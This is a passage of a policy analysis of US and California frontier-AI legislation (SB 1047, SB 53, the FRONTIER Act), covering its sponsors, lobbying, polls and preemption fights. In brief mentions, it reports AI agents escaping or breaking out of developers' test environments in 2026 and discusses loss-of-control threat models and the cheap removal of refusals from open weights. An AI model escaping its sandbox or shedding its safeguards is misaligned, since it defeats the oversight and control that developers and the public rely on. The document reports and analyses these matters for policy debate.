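Newsom argued in his message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models may prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and would have applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

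The first complaint implies that the bill covered too little, and the second that it covered too much. They are consistent only if the law ignores size and judges each system by its actual risk, an alternative Newsom raised in the message. His own example shows the difficulty with this approach. A small model that designs pathogens could run on one person's computer without making decisions about anybody or handling sensitive data, so a law on high-risk settings could miss it as easily as SB 1047 would have.

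The complaint about basic functions also overlooks that the bill required developers to consider the worst their models could do. The same weights can summarise email for one customer and write malware for another. A developer does not know in advance which customers will make dangerous requests, so it cannot limit its safeguards to them.

Supporters of the bill thought Newsom's point about small models was an argument for a broader law. The blogger thezvi took it to mean that the bill restricted smaller models too little, and found that a strange reason to veto it. But Newsom's criticism is stronger than this reply suggests, because officials could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold to cover a cheap specialised model.

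SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, also leaves out small specialised models and covers large ones regardless of how people use them. Fortune (2024) had reported that he wanted a future bill to focus only on AI in high-risk environments, but SB 53 does not. Its duties are lighter than those in SB 1047, which probably mattered more to him than scope, even though he said much less about it in his veto message.

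### Open-weight models and start-ups

LeCun wrote in July 2024 that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI", in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024). According to The Nation (2024), he also warned that Meta would be fine but "AI start-ups will just die". Lofgren argued that this might happen because small companies get advanced models from larger companies that publish theirs, and a large company held responsible for other people's misuse will stop publishing.

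Wiener often replied that the bill exempted start-ups because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. This does not address Lofgren's concern that the bill would hurt start-ups that use other companies' models. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* also argued that open weights let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. Open weights do have this benefit, but the original developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

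The final text of the bill supports some of the opponents' claims and contradicts others:

| Claim | Made by | Final text of SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could switch off models that others had downloaded | Li, Lofgren | Shutdown duty covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
| Developers would have to foresee every possible misuse | Li | Duties concerned listed harms, mostly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and required reasonable care |
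| Founders could go to jail for paperwork mistakes | Critics cited by The Nation | Legislators had removed the perjury penalty in August |
| Academic research would fall under the law if its funding grew | Li | True only for a model above both 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Developers would be responsible for copies they did not control | Lofgren, Ng | Largely true |

Li and Lofgren's claim about shutdown was already wrong when they made it in August, because the Assembly committee had narrowed the duty in June. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Dear Fei-Fei* that Li was also wrong about foreseeing misuse, because developers needed only reasonable safeguards against specific, severe harms.

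The claim in the last row was the serious one. SB 1047's definition of a "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Developers would also have had to test whether later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, could lead to critical harm. Suppose a model refuses to help with pathogens, but anyone with its weights can remove the refusals for $1,000. A company that sells access can keep the weights private and block suspicious users, but one that publishes the weights must assume that someone will remove the refusals. If the altered model could materially help cause mass casualties, the developer probably could not have published it under the bill.

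For models without dangerous abilities, the bill required testing and paperwork but did not prevent release. Supporters accepted the restriction on dangerous models, and Bengio wrote that compliance would not be trivial for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He cited an open model that nobody could withdraw, even though people were already using it on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material.

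Supporters also misdescribed the text. Gandhi wrote that responsibility would pass to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model. The final text also required at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $42 million at the chip speed and price used in the earlier examples. So if a company had spent $20 million fine-tuning a model, the original developer would still have been responsible.

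The definition of a derivative had the opposite flaw, because it listed fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $1,000. This was presumably a drafting error, and the duty to test for later modifications would have covered much of the gap.

Wiener did make real concessions. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that he presented the $10 million threshold and the limit to models under the developer's control as responses to the open-source community. Lofgren also feared that companies would leave California or withhold models from it, as Meta had withheld advanced multimodal models from Europe. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. That makes moving pointless, but it doesn't give companies a reason to release models there.

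Because the bill was vetoed, nobody knows how developers would have reacted to it. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Both were far below the bill's thresholds, so start-ups would have had strong open models with or without it. The bill also would not have stopped a dangerous open model of that size. SB 53 imposes no duty about derivatives and does not ban release, so the 2024 objection mostly does not apply to it.

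### Laws that cannot stop a dangerous model

Under SB 53 a company may state honestly that it cannot rule out losing control of its next model, and then train and release it. People who expect much stronger systems soon regard this as the law's central failure. Their argument has three steps:

1. Developers cannot reliably tell whether a very capable model will stay under control.
2. Such a model might cause irreversible harm during training or testing, before any report is due.
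3. Competition pushes each company to continue even if its own leaders are worried.

Critics who consider the laws too weak conclude that someone outside the company must be able to forbid a model before the company trains it. Under a licensing system, an agency would decide case by case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended licensing to the Senate in May 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues discussed it that summer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bengio and Hinton signed, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went furthest, calling for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They suggested international monitoring of anyone who owns more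 than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

Licensing depends on tests even more than SB 1047 did. No existing test can prove that a model is safe, so requiring developers to prove it amounts to a ban, which advocates of a halt consider the right outcome. If the agency must instead prove that a model is dangerous, it will rarely be able to refuse a licence. Legislators who want something between these outcomes need better tests first, as Lofgren argued.

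A halt would also be hard to enforce. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations. At the speeds used earlier, 1,000 chips reach that total in 29 days for about $1.4 million, which many companies and some universities could afford. Eight chips would need about ten years, which shows why Yudkowsky and Soares set their limit so low. But a limit that low would require inspectors to monitor thousands of ordinary research groups, and more efficient training methods would keep reducing the amount of compute that matters. No state or country could enforce a halt alone, since a developer could train elsewhere.

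A halt would also do more harm than SB 1047 if the forecast proved false. Supporters of the bill could argue that its light duty was worth having anyway. Advocates of a halt cannot argue this, because an unnecessary halt would delay new medicines and other benefits the models might have brought. They need either much more confidence in the forecast or the view that human extinction is bad enough to outweigh these losses even at a low probability.

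Ng wrote that some companies with proprietary models had lobbied for rules that would hamper their open-source competitors. Altman's support for licensing fits that suspicion but does not prove it, because a company may want a rule for both safety and profit. Wiener rejected licensing for a different reason, calling it "overly invasive".

OpenAI's agents escaped during testing in 2026, which strengthened the first two steps of the argument. But OpenAI stopped the agents, so the incidents do not show that a model has become impossible to control. On the third step, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* quotes Joseph Miller, founder of PauseAI UK, a group that supports slowing AI development. He thinks developers "probably aren't going to do it" without government intervention.

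### Positions that had changed by late 2026

| Who | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23 July 2024: would support SB 1047 only if amended | 21 August 2024: benefits "likely" outweigh costs; 2025: supported SB 53; mid-2026: Amodei wanted a government power to block deployment |
| OpenAI | 21 August 2024: opposed SB 1047; later opposed SB 53 | August 2026: asked California to strengthen SB 53; 9 September 2026: called for mandatory national rules |
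| Newsom | 29 September 2024: vetoed SB 1047 | 29 September 2025: signed SB 53 |
| Li | 6 August 2024: opposed SB 1047 | 17 June 2025: co-led a report that recommended disclosure, incident reporting and independent assessment |

Li's position changed the least. In 2024 she had said that she favoured legislation and had offered to work with Wiener on a different bill, and the report recommended less than SB 1047 had required.

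OpenAI changed its position the most, though it had never called the harms hypothetical. In its letter, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. Wiener replied that the company did not criticise "a single provision" of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI then lost the federal measures it had relied on when Trump revoked Biden's executive order and the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill it had endorsed, lapsed without a vote of the full Senate.

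A month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, its global affairs team asked California to amend SB 53. Chen (2026) reported the request on 22 August in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, and *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the details. OpenAI suggested requiring developers to monitor models for potential critical incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthening cybersecurity throughout development. It also endorsed "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that could later become a national standard.

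Monitoring would address the stage at which the agents escaped. But unless the Legislature also changed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect an escape and still have no duty to report it if nobody was hurt. The end of the Legislature's session on 31 August also limited the effect of the request.

Later in September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require an independent organisation to judge whether a developer's safety protocols reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. CBS News describes this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. The company did not endorse the rest of the bill.

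## Who drafted, sponsored and fought the bills

Companies and advocacy groups had been working on frontier bills for more than two years when OpenAI endorsed part of the FRONTIER Act. In California, some of the advocacy groups were official sponsors.

### What a sponsor does in California

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author. A sponsor is the legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage", according to the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms*. In Congress, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill (Micheli 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*), and New York and Illinois use the word in the same way. Scott Wiener was the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and nonprofits sponsored both. A former Capitol lobbyist told KQED that a sponsor may draft the bill, write the talking points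 and lobby for it.

KQED searched the bill analyses of the 2013–2014 session and found 712 bills with a listed sponsor. About 67% of them became law, compared with 43% of all bills. Sponsors may improve a bill's chances, but they also choose bills that are likely to pass, so these figures don't show how much sponsorship helps. Disclosing a sponsor is voluntary, and Roger Dickinson, a former assemblyman, said that nobody wants to admit that someone outside the Legislature wrote a bill. A list of sponsors may therefore leave out groups that did much of the work on a bill.

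### The sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's office named three sponsors for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund and the other two stayed on, with Encode Justice by then called Encode AI (Encode AI, 2025).

The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, helped write SB 1047, according to The American Prospect, and the Action Fund paid for a poll about it. According to Pirate Wires, an online publication critical of the bill, the Center received about $10 million in grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also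 an early investor in Anthropic.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, while in school, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Its funders have included the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. Economic Security California Action belongs to a national group that campaigns for guaranteed income and against concentrated corporate power. Its director, Teri Olle, presented SB 1047 as a way to hold Big Tech accountable.

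The people behind SB 53 had changed less since 2024 than the list of sponsors had. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Thomas Woodside, who had worked at the Center for AI Safety, founded the Secure AI Project. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel in 2024, had moved to Encode.

None of the sponsors based its public case on a prediction of when very capable AI would arrive. Calvin told KQED in 2024 that people could support SB 1047 without finding an AI takeover plausible, because models might help hackers take down infrastructure or help someone design a biological weapon.

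The dates in the legislative record came mostly from company executives. In its analyses of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks, "may not be far away". It cited Sam Altman's estimate of "a few thousand days" and Dario Amodei's view that it might come sooner. Altman was writing about superintelligence, a stronger system, and a few thousand days could mean anything from about five years to more than ten. The committee also cited *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within three years, and a newspaper article explaining why general intelligence is unlikely to arrive soon. Altman runs OpenAI, which opposed SB 53, and Amodei runs Anthropic, which supported it.

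### Following clauses into the law

One of the sponsors' ideas was CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers and start-ups would use for work they could not otherwise afford. On 8 February 2024 Economic Security California Action announced SB 1047 as a bill to create the cluster, in *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024). Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but the clause returned in SB 53. It requires a 14-member consortium of academics, union representatives, consumer advocates and technical experts to plan the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, provided the Legislature supplies the money. The clause, which had little to do with the danger of future models, survived the cuts of summer 2025, probably because it placed no duty on any company.

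The record shows that the group wanted CalCompute and eventually got it into law, but not that the group invented it. Wiener had published a framework bill, SB 294, in September 2023 that seems to have also proposed a state research cloud. The National Science Foundation had also opened a pilot of a similar national resource two weeks before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

SB 294 contained an earlier version of SB 1047's safety rules. According to *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it would have made laboratories test their most advanced models, tell the state how they planned to respond to dangers, and accept liability for foreseeable ones. Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, quotes the Action Fund's policy counsel saying that the Center created the fund "partially" because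 Wiener had contacted it. Wiener apparently had the outline before the sponsors supplied much of the detail.

Companies' requests can also be traced in the bills. The clearest example is Anthropic's letter of July 2024, because SB 1047's August amendments granted most of its requests. A year later, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had joined federal or European safety arrangements. The July 2025 text of SB 53 had no such clause. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that the Office of Emergency Services could now designate federal laws or guidance as meeting the state's requirements, if they were at least as strict. This gave OpenAI part of what it had asked for, but did not cover European arrangements. Other companies also wanted state and federal rules to match, so the timing does not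 prove that OpenAI's letter caused the change.

Brookings (2024) concluded that misrepresentations of SB 1047 had influenced its final amendments. The removal of the perjury penalty is one likely example, though Anthropic, which described the bill more accurately, had also asked for that change.

### New York, Illinois, Washington and Brussels

Outside California, official records rarely identify the group that drafted a bill. Assemblyman Alex Bores, a computer scientist, and Senator Andrew Gounardes carried New York's RAISE Act, and Encode campaigned for it. New York's legislators later rewrote the act to follow California's SB 53, so SB 53's sponsors influenced its wording whether or not they worked on the New York bill. They also influenced Illinois's SB 315, which repeats SB 53's definition of a foundation model. Illinois records who supports or opposes a bill at committee hearings, but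 supporting a bill is weak evidence of having drafted it.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, says it developed and championed the model of independent verification by licensed private organizations. Jack Clark and the law professor Gillian Hadfield had already proposed the underlying idea of licensed private regulators for AI in 2019.

Fathom backed California's SB 813 and then the FRONTIER Act, which would let verifiers compete and the government revoke their licences. On the day Trahan and Obernolte introduced the federal bill, Fathom also asked them to let officials act on gaps in a company's safety measures before a catastrophe was imminent. It named no donors in its announcement that day. Freedman gave no date for dangerous AI. He argued that the technology moves faster than any law, and he thought this favoured licensing verifiers over writing test methods into a statute.

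The Future of Life Institute worked on the AI Act in Brussels from an early stage. It had far more money than the Californian sponsors, since Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. It mainly asked that the Act cover general-purpose systems, which the Commission's first draft did not. It also runs artificialintelligenceact.eu and the EU AI Act Newsletter, so many people learn about the law from a group that lobbied on it.

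The final EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, but France and other governments had their own reasons for including them. The Future of Life Institute described its expectations about future AI more explicitly in its open letter of March 2023 than in its amendments to the Act. In the letter, it asked whether people should develop minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them.

OpenAI lobbied in Brussels too. In a 2022 paper for European officials, which TIME published the next year, it argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The final Act does not classify general-purpose models as high-risk merely because customers could use them for high-risk purposes. OpenAI again got the outcome it wanted, though many others wanted it too.

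The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, published its own model bill in April 2024. The bill would have created a federal agency to license the most advanced systems and given officials emergency powers to stop them, making it the strictest law that any of these American groups proposed. Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected very capable AI sooner than the other groups' founders did. No member of Congress is known to have introduced the bill, and the Center had the least visible effect on legislation of these groups. It closed in 2025 after running out of money.

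### The campaign against the Californian bills

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against SB 1047. According to The American Prospect, it hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and friend of Newsom, to press for a veto. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator lobbied formally in California for the first time and also hired a lobbyist with ties to the governor. Both firms also attacked the bill publicly. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener answered with an open letter about their "inaccurate, inflammatory statements".

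Both firms said they spoke for small companies, or "little tech". Both had invested in OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and Marc Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, another opponent. Those holdings gave the firms a reason to protect large developers, though they also had stakes in many small ones. Google wrote letters against the bill. On its campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the trade group Chamber of Progress, whose corporate partners include Google, warned that technology companies would leave the state and take their tax revenue with them.

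The Prospect also examined donations to Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, three House members who had urged a veto. Over their careers they had received about $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors, and another $1.5 million from software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill. The two sums made up nearly half of what their top 20 contributors had given. But these career totals include gifts from employees, and all three members represented parts of Silicon Valley, where these companies are major employers. They might well have opposed the bill without the donations.

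The industry was divided over SB 1047. Anthropic thought the amended bill was probably worth having, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, endorsed it in late August. Opposition to SB 53 was milder. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for amendments. Those three groups complained in a joint letter that the revenue threshold excluded risky small developers, although legislators had raised it to satisfy opponents.

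### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

In June 2024 the Assembly made outside audits compulsory under SB 1047 from 2028. A month later Gray Swan, a company that Hendrycks had co-founded and that sold tools for testing AI models, announced its public launch. Gorrell argued that Gray Swan's products seemed designed to supply the data such audits would need, so Hendrycks could profit from a bill that his own group had sponsored.

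Gray Swan replied that it was not and never would be an auditing company, and that its business did not depend on the bill. Fortune (2024) also reported that Hendrycks nevertheless gave up his whole stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stayed on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million.

The charge had some basis while he held the stake, because a law that requires testing increases demand for testing companies, even those that do no audits themselves. Giving up the stake removed that incentive, and someone who backed the bill mainly for profit would probably not have given up about $20 million to keep campaigning for it. But this could not show whether the stake had affected his earlier advice. His other tie was to xAI, which he advised on safety. He told TIME that he held no equity in the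 company and took a salary of $1 a year. Musk endorsed SB 1047 a few days after the two men discussed it.

### Rival polls on SB 1047

At least six polls in 2024 asked Californians about SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, ran four of them. The Action Fund's poll in May found 77% support. The California Chamber of Commerce publicised one that the firm Bold Decision ran in August, and Rosenblatt (2024) gives its full wording in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*. Four of the polls show how much the question mattered:

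| Poll | Date in 2024 | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | July | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision | 9–12 August | A new state agency, fines on small start-ups, companies leaving California | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute | Late August | Safety tests, and liability if a company failed to take proper precautions | 70% | not reported |
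| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | The bill's main duties, then arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

The July figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, and the late-August figure from the Prospect.

Bold Decision gave respondents only the case against the bill. Just before the question about it, the pollster told them that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to California within five years, in a state with about 18 million jobs. The question described fines of "tens of millions of dollars" on "small startup companies" that failed to carry out orders from state bureaucrats. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and by July it required developers only to consider official guidance. Wiener removed the new agency from the bill three days after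 interviewing ended, before the Chamber promoted the results. The Chamber told the Prospect that the question came from language in the bill.

The Institute's late-August question leaned the other way. It mentioned no costs or objections, and few people would oppose making companies liable for a catastrophe if they had neglected precautions.

The AI Policy Institute wrote the questions for its September poll with Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation who later proposed regulating companies instead of models. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the result. This poll is the best evidence of the six because an opponent helped word it. Support was 34 points higher than in the Chamber's poll, and the sampling error on that difference is only about five points. Bold Decision also offered a "neutral" answer, which 26% chose, and this probably lowered both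 its other totals.

Even in September, support depended on how the question was asked. The same respondents backed the bill by a margin of 37 points in the first question, 26 after hearing more of each side's arguments, and 15 after learning which politicians, companies and scientists were on each side. Most of them probably favoured some safety rules for large developers without knowing much about this bill.

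The polls also seem to conflict on whether the state should act, but the same voter could prefer a federal law and accept a state one while there was none. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought AI policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the September poll, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% wanted only federal rules.

Support in the polls did not decide the outcome. In the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of early August, 65% supported the bill as written, and the Institute reported that respondents did not want Anthropic's proposed changes. Wiener still adopted most of those changes within days, and Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks after the September poll.

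### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, OpenAI had a subpoena served on Calvin at his home. Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company, and OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin wrote in October that OpenAI had also demanded his private communications about SB 53. OpenAI also subpoenaed several other nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaching the new law.

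That month Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. Advocacy groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025).

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for asking who had paid for a brief in its own lawsuit. Its interest in messages about SB 53, the California safety bill, is harder to explain, because the bill had no bearing on the company's legal structure. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so OpenAI had some basis for suspecting a link between them. Calvin denied that Musk had any role in Encode, and nothing public shows that Musk was behind SB 53.

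### Political committees and the Bores race

By then both sides were preparing to spend on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who both gave as individuals. Meta set up separate committees for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which is led by two former members of Congress and supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

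Bores's campaign for a House seat in Manhattan was the first major test. His platform included independent safety tests for frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and committees that favour AI safety, some of them in the network that Anthropic funds, spent well over twice that to support him. On 23 June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

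Leading the Future's spending against Bores was not Lasher's only advantage. Lasher was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had Governor Kathy Hochul's endorsement. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent at least $10 million on his behalf, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Some observers thought the attacks helped Bores by making him better known. The attack advertisements dealt with Bores's past job at the data company Palantir and his donors, so the result does not show that voters rejected AI regulation. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the two AI companies that had taken an interest in the race.

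This race alone cannot show the effect of the money, because no one knows how Bores would have done without it. Polls taken before and after the advertisements would help, as would a comparison of many similar races with different amounts of spending.

Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about deterring other legislators. Transformer compares its approach to that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, apparently as a warning to others. This effect is the hardest to detect because legislators who drop a bill out of fear rarely say so. Early signs suggest that it is not strong. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after the primary, and in September Bores and Gounardes joined other state legislators in asking the laboratories to agree on a slower pace.

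## Federal bills and the overriding of state law

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. The US Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state ones, so Congress can include a clause in a bill that bars states from enforcing certain rules. Without such a clause, a court can still set aside a state rule that conflicts with a federal one, for example because no company could obey both. A preemption clause can act as a ceiling, which stops states from going further than Congress did, or as a floor, which overrides only weaker state rules. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state gave them 24, a ceiling would void the state's deadline, while a floor would leave it in place.

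Congress also has to decide how long the override lasts. For AI, that has become a dispute about how much the technology will have changed by the time the override ends.

### The ten-year freeze

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models and systems, without setting federal safety rules in their place. Dario Amodei argued in the *New York Times* in June that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that ten years was too far ahead to predict. He preferred a federal transparency standard, which could then replace state laws.

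The objection does not depend on his two-year timeline. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, it falls about 23-fold in three years and about 33,000-fold in ten. On that trend, a single chip of the speed assumed in earlier examples could do in three months in 2035 what took 10^26 operations in 2025. The trend may well not last, but calling a ten-year freeze prudent requires confidence that it will stop soon. Congress could have ended the freeze early, but that would have taken both houses and the president's signature, so the burden of acting would have fallen on whoever came to want regulation.

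Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut the freeze to five years, but Blackburn then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Blackburn, for one, worried mainly about children online and the misuse of musicians' voices, so the vote doesn't show that all 99 senators shared Amodei's forecast.

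### Pressure without a statute

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws himself with Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to contest state AI laws. It also denied part of the funding in a federal broadband programme to any state whose AI laws were "onerous".

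An executive order cannot void a state law. The task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and there is no federal statute on frontier models. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no power to override state law.

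Federal pressure may still have had some effect. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law based on notices, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier bill, HB 286, much like SB 53. The White House called the Utah bill "unfixable" in a February letter to the state Senate's majority leader. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). New York and Illinois, where Democrats control the legislature, finished their frontier statutes anyway.

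### Three years

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have imposed federal duties and overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models until three years after enactment. Trahan told Hendrix that she would preempt state law only in return for the strongest possible federal standard, and that an override without one would be a moratorium.

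She called the expiry date, which she put at December 2029, a "forcing function". As a warning, she cited Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what users post, which Congress has never had to re-examine. An expiry date means that people who want to keep the override must win the next vote, whereas the ten-year freeze put that burden on their opponents.

It is less clear whether the transparency and audit duties would also have expired. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that they would have lapsed with the override unless Congress renewed them, but the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions an expiry only for the override. If Congress did nothing in 2029, regulation would return to the states alone on the first account, while federal and state duties would both apply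 on the second.

The three-year limit did not satisfy many state legislators. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states warned in a letter that companies would use the clause to challenge state measures in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, said at a debate on 1 December, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, links his remark to a "Frontier AI Act", but the three-year clause comes from the June draft. The delay could also exceed three years. California took 23 months to go from the introduction of SB 1047 to a binding duty, so a state that started afresh when the override ended and moved at the same pace would have its own rules in late 2031.

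The draft's boundary between federal and state authority was also unclear. According to Trahan, states would have kept authority over anything that happens "upon or after" a model's release. A report that a developer must publish on the day of release could fall on either side. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described the draft as leaving laws like Illinois's SB 315 in place, but a court could easily have disagreed.

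### Tiers and licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors split off the frontier chapter and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. They based their case more on events than on forecasts. In a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

The bill adds duties in three tiers, using the revenue and spending lines set out earlier:

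| Tier | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | A published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; a yearly outside audit of compliance; registration, including the names of major owners; regular summaries of internal-use risk |
| Very large | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

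A developer would find it harder to use a framework that never mentions biology under this bill than under California law. The Under Secretary could require every framework to cover biology, and a very large developer's verifier must judge whether the developer's framework is adequate.

The bill treats protection as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting the probability and size of each. If a verifier expects a model to bring $200 billion of benefits and sees a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes. Regulators weigh drugs in a similar way, but the patient who takes a drug's risk also gets its benefit, while most victims of an AI disaster might never have used the model. The test also allows more danger from more useful models.

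The company has 14 days after each report to tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether the response is enough. The company must also send its findings to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted report. Verifiers have a reason to be frank because the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of any verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. The threat of lawsuits would be a much weaker incentive, because the bill protects verifiers from claims over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct.

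The company faces weaker pressure to fix a known weakness. It can be penalized up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to answer a report, but the penalty clause does not list leaving a known weakness in place, though regulations could make some corrections compulsory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, has made this criticism of outside testing in general. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that testers need "a complementary suite of tools" to change what companies do.

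### Orders to suspend a model

The strongest such tool in the bill is an emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If a verifier finds such a risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the company a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time.
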